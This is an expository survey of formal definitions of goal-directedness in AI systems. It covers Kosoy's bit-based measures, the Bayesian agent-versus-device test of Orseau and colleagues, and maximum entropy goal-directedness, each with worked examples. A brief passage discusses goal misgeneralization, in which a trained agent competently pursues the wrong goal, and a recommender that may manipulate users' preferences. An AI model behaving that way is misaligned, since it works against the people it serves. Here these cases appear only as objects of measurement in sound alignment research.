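The essay's example of a high telos is an imaginary AI that maximises the number of paperclips. Its behaviour would be very complex, because it would respond to every obstacle in a different way, but a short program could specify its goal by counting paperclips. A pocket calculator has almost no telos, because its only plausible goal is to display the right answer, and describing that goal takes as long as describing its behaviour. The essay places people somewhere in between. It also suggests that intelligence and telos are largely independent, and that we could build intelligent systems that don't want anything. Its evidence is that abstract thinking and the pursuit of reward happen in different parts of the brain, but this brief remark about anatomy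 is weak support for such broad conclusions.

A more serious weakness is that the utility function has to make the behaviour exactly optimal, so it has to account for every mistake. A chess beginner's utility function, for example, would have to reward each of their blunders. It could end up nearly as long as a description of their play, and their telos would be close to zero even though they are plainly trying to win.

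### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy's definition also charges for the length of the objective, but it tolerates mistakes. A policy π has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least g if there are a utility function U and a prior ζ such that, for every policy π′:

if E(U | ζ, π′) ≥ E(U | ζ, π), then K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + K(U) + g

The prior ζ represents the beliefs about the world that the explanation attributes to the system, not the observer's own beliefs. E(U | ζ, π) is the expected utility of the policy according to those beliefs. K is description length, ζ₀ is a simplicity prior over all computable environments, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises beliefs that depart from ζ₀. In words, any policy that does at least as well as π must be at least g bits more complex than the beliefs and the objective together.

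The definition counts the description length of a system's beliefs as well as its utility function, because strange beliefs can encode a policy just as well as a strange utility function can. Suppose a robot does nothing but wait. We could say that it wants a clean house and is convinced that any other action would burn the house down. Waiting is then optimal for an ordinary objective, but the strange belief makes the description longer.

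For example, suppose the objective takes 5 bits, the beliefs are standard and add no bits, and the simplest policy that does as well as the robot takes 12 bits. For this explanation, g is 12 − 5 = 7. Padding the robot's own program to 1,000 bits would not raise g, because a 12-bit policy would still do as well. If someone found a 9-bit policy that did as well, g would fall to 4.

Kosoy observes that, for a fixed objective and fixed beliefs, g is essentially optimisation power measured over whole policies instead of outcomes, with more weight on simpler policies. The robot calculation is the same but with equal weights, subtracting 5 bits for the objective from 11.4 bits of optimisation power.

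### When the optimal policy is easy to describe

If description length is taken literally, this definition seems to fail, because "the optimal policy for U and ζ" is itself a short description of a policy. Suppose a program to find the optimal policy takes 20 bits. The best policy for a 5-bit objective and 10-bit beliefs then has a description of at most 35 bits, however many situations it covers, so g can't exceed 20. The same argument removes most of the apparent 98-bit saving for the robot with 80 situations. The earlier count used 2 bits for each of the robot's actions, but "do whatever best serves the objective" would have described them all in about 25.

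Kosoy's first remedy was to count computation as well as length. The new measure, C, is a sum, with adjustable weights, of five quantities: the length of a program, the time and memory needed to run the policy it produces, and the time and memory needed to prepare that policy. In a machine-learning system, preparation corresponds to training. Kosoy takes the logarithm of the times, so a brute-force search through all strings of n bits adds about as much to C as writing an n-bit answer into the program.

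Suppose a puzzle's solution is a string of 40 bits. A short program can check a proposed solution quickly, but no method finds one faster than trying every string. Let the objective "solve the puzzle" have a complexity of 15 bits, including the time it takes to check an answer. A policy that solves the puzzle must either contain the 40-bit answer or search for it, and by this measure both come to about 40 bits, so g is about 25. The phrase "the optimal policy" is still short, but finding that policy takes a lot of computation. Chess is similar, since checkmate is easy to recognise but hard to bring about.

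Kosoy later noticed that the definition can also work without a penalty for computation, because of the simplicity prior ζ₀. Each environment in ζ₀ is computable, but the prior as a whole is not. Beliefs equal to ζ₀ incur no penalty, since they don't depart from it, but no computer could run "the optimal policy given these beliefs" as a program, so the 20-bit shortcut is unavailable. If no computable policy does as well as π, then g is infinite, and Kosoy calls π perfectly goal-directed. The standard example is AIXI, an idealised agent devised by Marcus Hutter that starts from a simplicity prior and always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

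Shane Legg and Hutter's earlier measure of intelligence scores a policy by its expected reward under the simplicity prior. Kosoy points out that this score depends heavily on the choice of universal programming language. In some languages, even AIXI repeats one action forever, because the prior gives so much weight to environments where any other action leads to permanently low reward. Changing the language alters Kosoy's g only by a constant. Legg and Hutter also fix the objective in advance, whereas Kosoy's definition involves searching for one.

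### The wrapper objection

A commenter thought that the 1-or-0 function would defeat the definition anyway, because a small wrapper turns any policy into a reward function barely more complex than the policy. The commenter asked whether Kosoy had a way around this, or whether the small overhead was supposed to separate goal-directed policies from the rest.

Kosoy answered that the overhead has to be substantially negative. With the wrapped reward function, C(U) is about equal to C(π), so g is about zero. A policy can have a high g only if it has some other objective that is much simpler than the policy itself.

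The commenter objected that the wrapper also works in reverse, so any trick for shortening the reward function would shorten the policy too, and C(π) could never be much larger than C(U). Kosoy replied that this holds for the wrapped function but not for others. This seems right, because the wrapped function, "1 for doing what this policy does", contains the policy, and a few instructions can extract it. The reward function in the puzzle, "1 for a string that passes the check", doesn't contain the string in a form that a program can extract with little computation.

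Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations of behaviour are harder to dismiss in this way, because they vary the planner as well as the reward. Kosoy's definition excludes them because it allows only objectives that the policy serves well, which leaves out anti-rational and indifferent planners. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this restriction is a normative assumption, though a mild one if the aim is to recognise agents that are good at getting what they want.

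### Two conjectures

Kosoy's first conjecture is that chance is unlikely to produce intelligence. Under this conjecture, if a random process picks policies, their average g is at most a constant multiple of the complexity of the process.

Chance alone can easily produce a complex policy. If coin flips determine the action in each of 80 situations, the resulting policy almost certainly has no description much shorter than 160 bits. But the instruction to flip coins might take only 10 bits, so if the conjecture is true, the average g should be at most on the order of 10, and nearly all of the policy's bits would be irrelevant to achieving any objective.

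We can do a similar check for the eight-situation robot. If the observer allows 32 objectives, at most 32 × 25 = 800 policies help in at least seven situations according to at least one of them. That is 1.2% of the 65,536 possible policies, so a random policy rarely saves 6.4 bits, even if the observer chooses among the 32 objectives after seeing what it does. The number of objectives must be limited because if all 65,536 were allowed, every policy would be perfect for one of them.

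The second conjecture is that intelligent agents have well-defined beliefs and utility functions. More exactly, suppose two pairs of beliefs and objectives both give the same policy a high enough g. Then an agent that was optimal under the second pair would also be nearly optimal under the first. Kosoy considered this conjecture especially important because it opposes Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences.

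A commenter replied that the conjecture doesn't show that anyone can infer the utility function, since two different functions can share an optimal policy. Kosoy accepted this but was interested in helping people, which a machine can do without identifying their utility function, as long as its actions serve that function. If a person already acts optimally, the machine can copy them. The interesting case is a person who does as well as their limited thinking time allows, helped by a machine that can compute for longer. Kosoy added that the formal statement of the conjecture was probably false, although some other version might hold.

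### Later versions

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy's 2023 overview of a research programme on the mathematics of agents, revises the definition and calls it the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM. The system's beliefs now have to be a simplicity prior based on some universal programming language M. The score is the highest value, over all choices of U and M, of:

K(simplest policy that does at least as well as π) − K(U, M)

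No computable policy can score much higher than its own description length, so *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* interprets the score as roughly the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. Kosoy also lists a variant that replaces the simplest equally good policy with the probability that a random policy does as well. The robot's ledger is a simple case of that variant. Whether the two versions always agree to within a constant is an open problem.

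Kosoy suggests inferring an objective from the utility functions that score highest or close to it. Kosoy doesn't expect a stable answer for every system, because "there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock", but hopes for one as the score becomes very large. A new conjecture made this precise for perfectly goal-directed agents: if the same policy is optimal for two utility functions, then around any given history one should be a rescaled and shifted copy of the other.

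This conjecture was also false. A reader asked about a Go program that assigns −1.01 instead of −1 to a position it would never reach. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture failed and gave a simpler counterexample, a utility function identical to the first except that it is zero after some action the agent never takes.

One suggested fix was to let utility depend only on what the agent observes. Another commenter then constructed two objectives that both reward an unbroken run of good observations, such as days without a spill. A run of k days scores 1 − 1/2ᵏ under the first objective and 1 − 1/3ᵏ under the second. Given reasonable beliefs, the same policy of always prolonging the run is optimal for both, but the objectives rank some gambles differently. Suppose the choice is between exactly two good days and a gamble with a 60% chance of an endless run and a 40% chance of only one good day. The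 gamble scores higher under the first objective (0.80 against 0.75), while the two days score higher under the second (0.89 against 0.87). The commenter conceded that such a simple policy scores low on goal-directedness, so the example doesn't settle the question for perfectly goal-directed agents, but suspected that they have the same problem.

Another reader found a flaw that seems to me more damaging than the failed conjecture, because it concerns systems somebody might want to classify.

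AIXI is uncomputable, but programs can approximate it, and a larger setting gives a better approximation. A few symbols can specify an astronomically large setting, for instance with the Ackermann function, which grows very fast. The resulting program would pursue its objective very powerfully but still have a short description, so its score would be low. Kosoy called this an important point and said it is why the version without a penalty for computation is only a toy model. The uncomputable prior therefore makes the definition work for ideal agents, but for programs that could exist, the definition depends mostly on the penalty for computation.

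*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, defines a related measure. Infra-Bayesian theories let an agent hold a set of probability distributions and prepare for the worst of them. In the physicalist version, the agent is one of the computations that the universe runs, with no fixed boundary between it and its environment. Its intelligence is minus the logarithm of the probability that a policy drawn from some baseline would incur a loss no greater than its own. The loss function is given in advance, so the measure includes no penalty for the length of its description. The measure therefore shows how well a program pursues a chosen objective but doesn't help to find one. The score is always finite because the definition covers only computable agents.

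Kosoy hopes to combine this framework with ADAM into an "agent detector", which would first establish which computations the universe runs and then which of those are agents. This would address what counts as the system's behaviour, which every measure in bits assumes is already settled. A person's outputs might be muscle contractions or signals leaving the cortex, and the shortest description could differ between the two. However, the framework required that running more computations never makes things worse, so the destruction of the universe would always be the worst possible outcome, although people can easily imagine worse. Kosoy has since reported a "seemingly satisfactory" solution.

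*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades AI agents by the complexity of their goals, from no goal to unbounded goal complexity, and explains the scale in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. The higher grades mostly describe agents that can divide a goal into many subgoals and balance them against one another. That complexity is in how an agent pursues a goal, and a goal that takes only a few words to state, such as winning at chess, can require a great deal of it. The scale therefore need not conflict with Kosoy's measure, in which a long objective counts against a system.

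*Measuring intelligence and reverse-engineering goals* proposes inferring an agent's objective last, after measuring how well the agent achieves things that are useful for almost any goal, such as harnessing energy. The objective is then inferred from differences between agents that do equally well. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser, for example, would behave alike for a long time but differ in what they finally manufacture. The method avoids assuming that, say, a mouse's brain contains a utility function. But the essay acknowledges that an agent that wanted to die as quickly as possible would score badly even if it pursued that goal skilfully.

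*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions whether any such measure can be objective, arguing that goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. The measures in this section do depend on choices that the behaviour doesn't determine, including the programming language, the weight given to computation and the boundary of the system. But once an observer has made those choices, the number of bits saved is fixed. The choices also matter less when the saving is large. A change of language could easily eliminate the 6.4 bits saved on a robot with eight situations, but is much less likely to eliminate a saving of thousands of bits.

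## How can an observer calculate the odds that a system is an agent?

An observer may be able to tell that objectives in general predict a system's behaviour better than mechanical rules do, even without knowing which objective the system has or which rule it follows. Orseau and colleagues turned this idea into a calculation. They sort all explanations into two families. A *device* is an input-output rule that gives the probability of each action directly. An *agent* has a utility function and acts to maximise it, with occasional errors.

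Each family predicts the system's actions by averaging the predictions of its members, weighted by their prior probabilities. Statisticians call this a *mixture*.

P(actions | device) = sum over all rules of (weight of the rule) × (probability the rule gives the actions)

P(actions | agent) = sum over all goals of (weight of the goal) × (probability an agent with that goal takes the actions)

Orseau and colleagues give the two families equal prior probability, so Bayes' rule reduces to:

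P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) / [P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device)]

The weights within each family add up to 1, so adding members to a family doesn't increase its total weight. The observer can add a 1-or-0 utility function for every possible behaviour, but each function must then have a tiny share of the weight.

### Ten steps along a corridor

The test world is a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A yellow triangle moves up, down, left or right. It has four possible goals, one for each balloon, and each goal has a weight of 1/4. For each goal, the observer works out the best moves from every square. The agent makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. Since the observer doesn't know ε, the calculation averages over every value from 0 to 1. If each step has exactly one best move, a path of T steps with k errors has probability

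1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, k) × (1/3)ᵏ

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to place k errors among T steps, and the 1/3 is there because each error could be any of three moves. A perfect ten-step path gets 1/11 and one with two errors gets 1/4,455. Guessing all ten moves at random would succeed about once in a million tries, so the goal is still a good explanation after two mistakes.

A device in this world responds only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which may be a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons. The four possible last moves and six kinds of cell give 24 contexts, and so about 280 trillion deterministic rules. The device family also includes rules with any degree of randomness. In each context, the observer initially treats every division of probability among the four moves as equally plausible. If the triangle has been in a context n times and made a particular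 move m times there, the probability that it makes that move the next time it is in that context is (m + 1)/(n + 4).

Suppose the triangle is already moving right, and moves right ten more times along an empty corridor to the red balloon. Suppose moving right is always the only best move towards red and never the best move towards another balloon. The device mixture gives this path a probability of 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × … × 10/13 = 1/286. The agent mixture gives it 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44, or very slightly more counting the other three goals. The odds are therefore about 6.5 to 1 in favour of an agent. A route with corners would usually widen the gap, because the device mixture has to learn what the triangle does in each new context, while the goal and the map determine the agent's route.

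### Charging for computation

The four balloons and 24 contexts are specific to one small grid. For systems in general, Orseau and colleagues consider a device family that includes every computable rule, weighted by a simplicity prior. This has the same drawback as Kosoy's measure without a penalty for computation, because a device can use a short program that finds the best action for any goal, and so reproduce any agent's behaviour. If that program takes 20 bits, the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed about a million to one, however long the observer watches.

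Their remedy is also similar to Kosoy's. They suggest a *speed prior*, which penalises programs for running time as well as length, so that imitating an agent incurs a large penalty.

This creates the opposite problem, because agents are still not penalised for the complexity of their planning. Any device can be redescribed as an agent with a 1-or-0 utility function, so nearly everything might now look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues propose giving a goal of L bits a weight of 2⁻²ᴸ instead of 2⁻ᴸ. This reduces the weight of a 5-bit goal by a further factor of 2⁵, and the weight of a utility function that copies a 1,000-bit rule by a further factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The correction rightly penalises complex goals more, but they give no reason for doubling the exponent rather than tripling it, and none of their experiments uses the universal version.

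### The gridworld results

Orseau and colleagues score each mixture's prediction of a path by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the triangle's moves. Scores are measured in *nats*, and lower is better. A difference of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72 in favour of the lower-scoring mixture.

| Path | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for a device |
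| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| 100 random steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |

We can roughly reproduce the device score for circling by assuming the loop keeps returning to the same four contexts. The learning rule above then gives about 18.1 nats for 25 steps. Guessing every move at random would score 34.7 nats, so no balloon, taken as the goal, explains the circling even as well as chance.

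Random guessing would also beat both mixtures on the random path, with a score of 138.6. The method still gives a 92% probability of a device because it assumes that every path comes from one family or the other. Both families contain members that act almost at random (the best-fitting agent makes an error about 60% of the time). The device mixture scored better only because it assigned slightly less probability to patterns that weren't there, so I wouldn't treat the 92% as evidence of a device.

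The triangle that took nearly twice as many steps as it needed has a higher probability of being an agent than the one that went straight to its balloon. This is reasonable, since the longer path provides more evidence and its balloon was hard to reach by accident. But it means the probability can't measure how well or how strongly a system pursues its goal.

In another experiment the triangle turned whenever it met a wall. A simple reactive rule predicts its path better than a goal of avoiding walls does. The published figures for this path are inconsistent. The scores of 20.09 for the device and 45.55 for the agent differ by 25.46 nats, but the reported probability of an agent implies a difference of 17.24 nats. Both differences strongly favour the device.

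### Goals that change

One triangle headed towards a balloon but turned before reaching it and went to the green one. No single goal explains this path well. The agent mixture scored 92.14 nats and the device mixture 64.49, where lower is better. The difference gives odds of about a trillion to one in favour of a device.

Orseau and colleagues then let the agent change its goal. Under their *switching prior*, the agent keeps its current goal at step t with probability t/(t + 1) and otherwise draws a new one. Its score on the same path was 30.30 nats, and the odds became about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent.

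When the agent never changes its goal, the switching prior lowers the log-probability of its path only slightly, by at most 3.9 nats over 50 steps. The prior also does not make every path look like the work of an agent that keeps changing its goal. A switch at step 20 lowers the log-probability by about 4.4 nats, while guessing one move at random lowers it by only 1.4, so a new goal has to explain several moves before it is worth introducing. However, only the agents were allowed to change partway. A device that changes its rule halfway might also have predicted the path better than a fixed one, and a fairer comparison would have included such devices.

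The idea that observers should allow for changing goals came from psychology. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) modelled how people infer a goal from a route. Its model observer assumes that an agent usually takes an efficient path to its goal, and uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the path. In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a maze with three marked goals and, at various points, rated how likely each goal was. In the second, 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path before judging what the dot had been aiming for earlier. In the third, 23 people saw one or more complete routes and predicted which way the dot would go from a new starting point.

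The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's judgments.

| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last model is a rule of thumb that picks whichever goal the dot has just moved towards. It did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, because the two models agreed on most paths. They differed when the dot's latest moves fitted two goals equally well. In some mazes, for example, a gap in a wall offered a short cut to goal B. If the dot went round the wall instead, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the latest moves fitted both. Under the rule of thumb, the two goals were about equally likely.

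A model that allows enough stops could fit any route by placing a stop at every bend. Baker and colleagues avoid this by giving goals with stops a lower prior probability. One small detour is then probably noise, but several routes that start in different places and all pass through the same out-of-the-way square are good evidence of a stop there. People's predictions followed this pattern closely.

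The experimenters told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens, so the results concern which goal a dot has, not whether it has one. For inferring whether something has a goal at all, Baker and colleagues outlined a two-level model. The upper level chooses between intentional, animate and inanimate explanations, and the lower level chooses a specific explanation within that category, such as a particular goal. Choosing between agent and device is a simple case of this scheme. Orseau and colleagues did not compare their results with people's judgments, though they thought it would be worth doing.

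### How much depends on the prior

The triangle's straight path to its balloon favoured the agent hypothesis by 6.85 nats, or about 940 to 1, assuming only four possible goals. If the observer instead considers 4,000 equally likely goals, and none of the new ones fits the path, the weight of each original goal falls from 1/4 to 1/4,000. This lowers the agent mixture's log-likelihood by 6.9 nats. The odds fall to 0.94 to 1, and the probability of an agent drops from 99.9% to just under one half. An observer who kept the four goals but initially thought agents were 1,000 times rarer than devices would reach the same result.

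The device family involves similar choices. Orseau and colleagues' devices learn what to do separately for each direction of travel, so they have to learn "always turn left" four times. If the observer described moves relative to the triangle's heading, they would have to learn it only once, and the negative log-probability of circling for 25 steps would be about 8 nats instead of 18. This change might also reduce the agent's 7-nat lead on the straight route, depending on how many turns the route contained. The two families also use different information, since the agent's planner uses the whole map while the device receives information only about the cell ahead.

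Observing more behaviour solves only part of this problem. Adding irrelevant goals lowers the odds of an agent by a fixed factor, which the evidence from a long enough path will outweigh. The observer would need hundreds of trillions of times as many goals to cancel the 34 nats in the goal-switching case. But if the device family leaves out the rule the system follows, its predictions may be worse than the agent hypothesis's at every step, and the odds in favour of an agent can keep growing as long as the observer watches. Very high odds may therefore mean only that the list of devices was too short, which worries me more than the choice between four goals and 4,000.

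### The preferences of a pattern

Three years before *Agents and Devices*, Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, had used Bayes' rule to attribute preferences to any pattern in a physical world. The aim was to give a precise form to a moral theory that adds up everyone's preferences. The world in question is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state by fixed rules, and nothing in it comes labelled as an agent. For a pattern and a utility function u,

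P(u | pattern) = P(pattern | u) × P(u) / P(pattern)

P(u) can be a simplicity prior. P(pattern | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser trying to maximise u would pick this pattern. If many patterns serve u equally well, each has a low probability because the chooser could have picked any of them. This is why we don't usually say that something wants to increase entropy (roughly, disorder), which tends to rise whether or not the thing is there.

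Suppose there are 1,000 possible patterns. A utility function maximised by only one pattern gives that pattern a probability of 1, while a function that is indifferent between all patterns gives it 1/1,000. But specifying one pattern in 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so a simplicity prior cancels the first function's advantage. For an arbitrary pattern, a preference for exactly that pattern and complete indifference are therefore about equally likely. Oesterheld hoped that, for meaningless patterns, most of the weight would fall on indifference, but also warned that trivial preferences might dominate the total. This example suggests that the warning was justified.

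Oesterheld treats "u is the pattern's goal" and "someone who wanted u chose the pattern" as the same hypothesis. On that reading, Filan's bottle cap prefers to keep water in the bottle. The formula is also impossible to compute, as Oesterheld acknowledges, so nobody has been able to check which patterns it would favour.

### Later tests and extensions

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used the agents and devices framework to distinguish two ways a trained system can fail in new conditions. It may stop acting competently, or it may competently pursue the wrong goal. They classify a failure as pursuit of the wrong goal if the system earns little reward but the agent mixture still predicts its paths better, on average, than the device mixture.

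Orseau, a co-author with Langosco and colleagues, tested this definition in a 20-by-20 grid where any accessible square could be the goal. Paths that led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be scored 14.1 nats for the agent and 30 for the device. Paths that mostly wandered at random, to imitate a system that had memorised one route but started somewhere else, scored 72 and 69, for a 7% probability of an agent. The method can therefore handle around 100 times as many goals as in the original experiments. But a script produced all these paths, and the efficient ones were shortest paths to a square on the list of goals, which is what the agent mixture predicts. Langosco and colleagues say that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

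Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to make the calculation easier. They divide the probability of getting a policy by optimising a randomly chosen reward function by the probability of getting it by choosing actions at random. In the earlier example, a robot can stay where it is or move between a kitchen and a hall. If each room has a random reward, the best policy is always to go to the better room and stay there. "End up in the kitchen" and "end up in the hall" each have probability 1/2 under optimisation and 1/4 under random choice, a ratio of 2. "Never move" and "always move" have a ratio of 0, because they are optimal only if the rewards are exactly equal.

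This ratio is informative only if actions in one situation affect what happens next. For the household robot with eight unrelated situations, optimising a random objective makes every policy equally likely, so the ratio is always 1.

Larger environments have too many reward functions to enumerate. Xu and Rivera instead train a classifier on equal numbers of optimised and random policies. If it gives a policy a probability p of being optimised, the estimated ratio is p/(1 − p). In 10,000 random environments with ten states each, the most useful clue was whether the policy stayed put, which optimised policies did less often. They also trained versions of the language model Llama 2 to predict either every token (a word or piece of a word) or just one random token in each text. A classifier using the models' internal activity could distinguish these versions, even on a new set of maths problems.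 This shows that the training signal affects the models' internal activity, but it is weak evidence about goals, because the experiment did not establish that either version had one.

Other researchers don't calculate the odds. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) asks only whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with those of a rational agent that updates its beliefs about a partly hidden world and acts optimally on them. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) also attributes goals and beliefs to systems, including ones that behave randomly, but acknowledges that it can't identify the systems for which the intentional stance is more productive than the physical one. The agent and device mixtures were meant to supply that comparison. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, still lists precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" among the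 field's needs.

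## How can goal-directedness be measured on a scale?

Orseau and colleagues' method gives the probability that a system is an agent, but not how strongly it pursues its goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues propose a graded score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). Like Dennett, they tie goals to prediction. The better an objective predicts what a system does, compared with chance, the higher the system scores for that objective.

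An observer can predict very little from an objective without also assuming how well the system pursues it. If the observer assumes perfection, a single mistake refutes the explanation. So the observer considers every level of success that is possible in the environment and, for each one, takes the most random policy (the one with the highest *entropy*) that reaches that level on average. This choice avoids assumptions that the objective doesn't support. For instance, a model of someone trying to win at chess shouldn't also assume that they like moving knights.

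The observer then checks how well each of these policies predicts the system's actions, and keeps the best:

MEG = average of the sum, over all decisions, of [log(probability the best policy gives the action) − log(probability of the action under random choice)]

The average is over what the system actually does, and the score is in nats.

### The mouse and the cheese

MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can see which. The mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1, the mouse's expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

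For each level of success, the most random policy approaches the cheese with a fixed probability, whichever side the cheese is on. The table shows how well several of these policies predict the mouse's behaviour.

| Predicted probability of approaching | Average log-probability | Gain over chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.59 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | −0.54 | 0.15 |
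| 0.99 | −0.93 | −0.24 |

The best prediction is 0.8, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese is perfectly predictable from the objective, so its average log-probability is 0 and it scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats.

Predictability alone isn't enough for a high score. A mouse that always goes left is completely predictable, but it scores 0 for wanting cheese, because it finds the cheese only half the time and no policy in the table predicts its behaviour better than a coin flip does.

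We can also read the score as evidence. Ten moves by the 0.8 mouse give about 1.9 nats on average, or odds of roughly 7 to 1 for cheese-seeking over random movement. Ten moves by the perfect mouse give 1,024 to 1. But MEG compares the goal only with random behaviour. A correctly wired thermostat always follows the single best policy for comfort, so it gets the same 0.69 nats per decision as the perfect mouse. Orseau and colleagues would also have compared the goal with a simple mechanical rule, which would have accounted for the thermostat's behaviour about as well. A high MEG therefore doesn't show that a goal adds something to the best mechanical account, as Bennett requires.

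### Three properties

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utility function by any nonzero number, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change the score. A simpler method lacks this property. It fixes the agent's sensitivity to differences in utility, then plugs the utility function straight into the Boltzmann formula. By that method, the 0.8 mouse would score 0.17 if cheese were worth 1 and its absence −1. With values of 2 and −2, the same mouse would score −0.13, worse than chance, although its behaviour and preferences haven't changed. MEG avoids this because the observer searches over all levels of competence, so doubling the utilities halves the best-fitting sensitivity.

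They also prove that the score lies between zero and the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of options. A policy that chooses at random scores zero, and a policy that is the only optimal one scores the maximum. The household robot has four actions in each of eight situations, so its maximum is 16 bits if it meets each situation once. A robot that always helps also has an optimisation power of 16 bits, but the two measures differ for less successful robots.

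| Situations in which the robot helps | MEG | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 bits | 16 bits |
| 7 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| 6 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 3.3 | 0 |

For a robot that helps in seven of eight situations, the best-fitting policy helps with probability 7/8 in each and splits the remaining 1/8 evenly among the three unhelpful actions. That policy can't predict which situation the robot gets wrong, so the one mistake adds about 6 bits to the total log loss across the eight situations.

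The last property is that a system scores zero for any utility function it cannot influence. Suppose the utility function depends only on the weather, which the mouse cannot affect. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so the only policy left for predicting the mouse's behaviour is the completely random one. That policy is also the baseline, so it predicts no better than the baseline and the score is zero.

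### Why a minimiser can score as high as a maximiser

In the bottom row of the table, a robot that never helps scores more than one that helps at random. This is because the number by which we multiply the utility function can be negative, so a policy gets the same score for an objective and for its exact opposite. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for wanting cheese, the same as one that always runs towards it.

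The mouse's two scores are equal because it has only one policy that always gets the cheese and one that always misses it. The robot has one policy that always helps and 6,561 that never help. Never helping is therefore weaker evidence of deliberate obstruction (3.3 bits) than always helping is of deliberate help.

MacDermott and colleagues defend this feature by arguing that the score should measure how unlikely a result is to be an accident, and reliably terrible results are no more accidental than reliably good ones. They also offer a signed version, which is negative when the policy does worse than random choice. The unsigned score seems right for detecting that something is steering an outcome, but it is a poor guide to what will happen next, so an observer should always report the direction too.

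### Unknown objectives and intermediate goals

Often the observer has only a vague suspicion about the objective. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that might be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown way. The observer can then choose the variables that might matter, compute the score for every utility function over them, and take the highest. If the only variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, rescaling leaves three cases to check: the mouse wants the cheese, wants to avoid it, or doesn't care. The first two cases always get the same score.

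Taking the maximum involves no prior over objectives, so complicated objectives aren't penalised. The 1-or-0 function would therefore give every deterministic policy a perfect score if the variables included the system's own actions. Kosoy prevents this by penalising longer objectives. MacDermott and colleagues prevent it by leaving out the actions, for example by letting utility depend only on the states of a grid. This works as long as the states don't reveal the actions. If the state contained a log of every move so far, the 1-or-0 function could be defined using the log.

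They also prove a theorem about intermediate goals. Suppose a system's decisions affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, so that once the intermediate outcome is known, the decisions give no further information about the final one. Then the system scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. The proof assigns each intermediate outcome the average utility of the final outcomes it leads to. Every policy keeps the same expected utility, so any prediction of the system's decisions based on utilities over final outcomes can also be made using utilities over intermediate outcomes.

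Suppose a mouse wants to be full tonight, and eating the cheese raises its chance of being full from 0.1 to 0.9. If it approaches the cheese 80% of the time, its goal-directedness score is 0.19, whether the goal is taken to be getting the cheese or being full. An observer can therefore measure the mouse's goal-directedness without waiting until tonight. As MacDermott and colleagues put it, an agent that is goal-directed about next week must also be goal-directed about tomorrow.

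The condition matters, though. The perfect mouse goes left half the time and right half the time, so it scores 0 if the observer records only where it ends up. The condition fails in this case because whether the mouse gets the cheese also depends on where the cheese was. If the observer records both positions, the condition holds and the mouse scores 0.69 again. Similarly, a long-term planner whose needs tomorrow depend on circumstances can look aimless if the record of tomorrow leaves those circumstances out.

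### How to calculate it

When there is only one decision, the most random policies are the Boltzmann-rational policies used in inverse reinforcement learning. These multiply each expected utility by a number β, which represents the agent's sensitivity to utility. For the mouse that approaches the cheese with probability 0.8, the best β is log 2, or about 0.69, which makes approaching the cheese four times as likely as avoiding it.

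With many decisions in a row, the value of a move depends on later moves. An algorithm called soft value iteration handles this by working backwards from the last step, assuming the agent will be as error-prone later as it is now. The observer guesses a value for β, computes the policy, and compares its expected utility with the system's. The observer then raises β if the system does better and lowers it if the system does worse. The real mouse earns 0.6, while the model mouse earns 0.46 at β = 0.5 and 0.76 at β = 1, so the best β lies between them. Predictive accuracy has a single peak as β varies, so the search can't get stuck before reaching it. For a perfect system the best β is infinite, so the calculation can only approach the true score.

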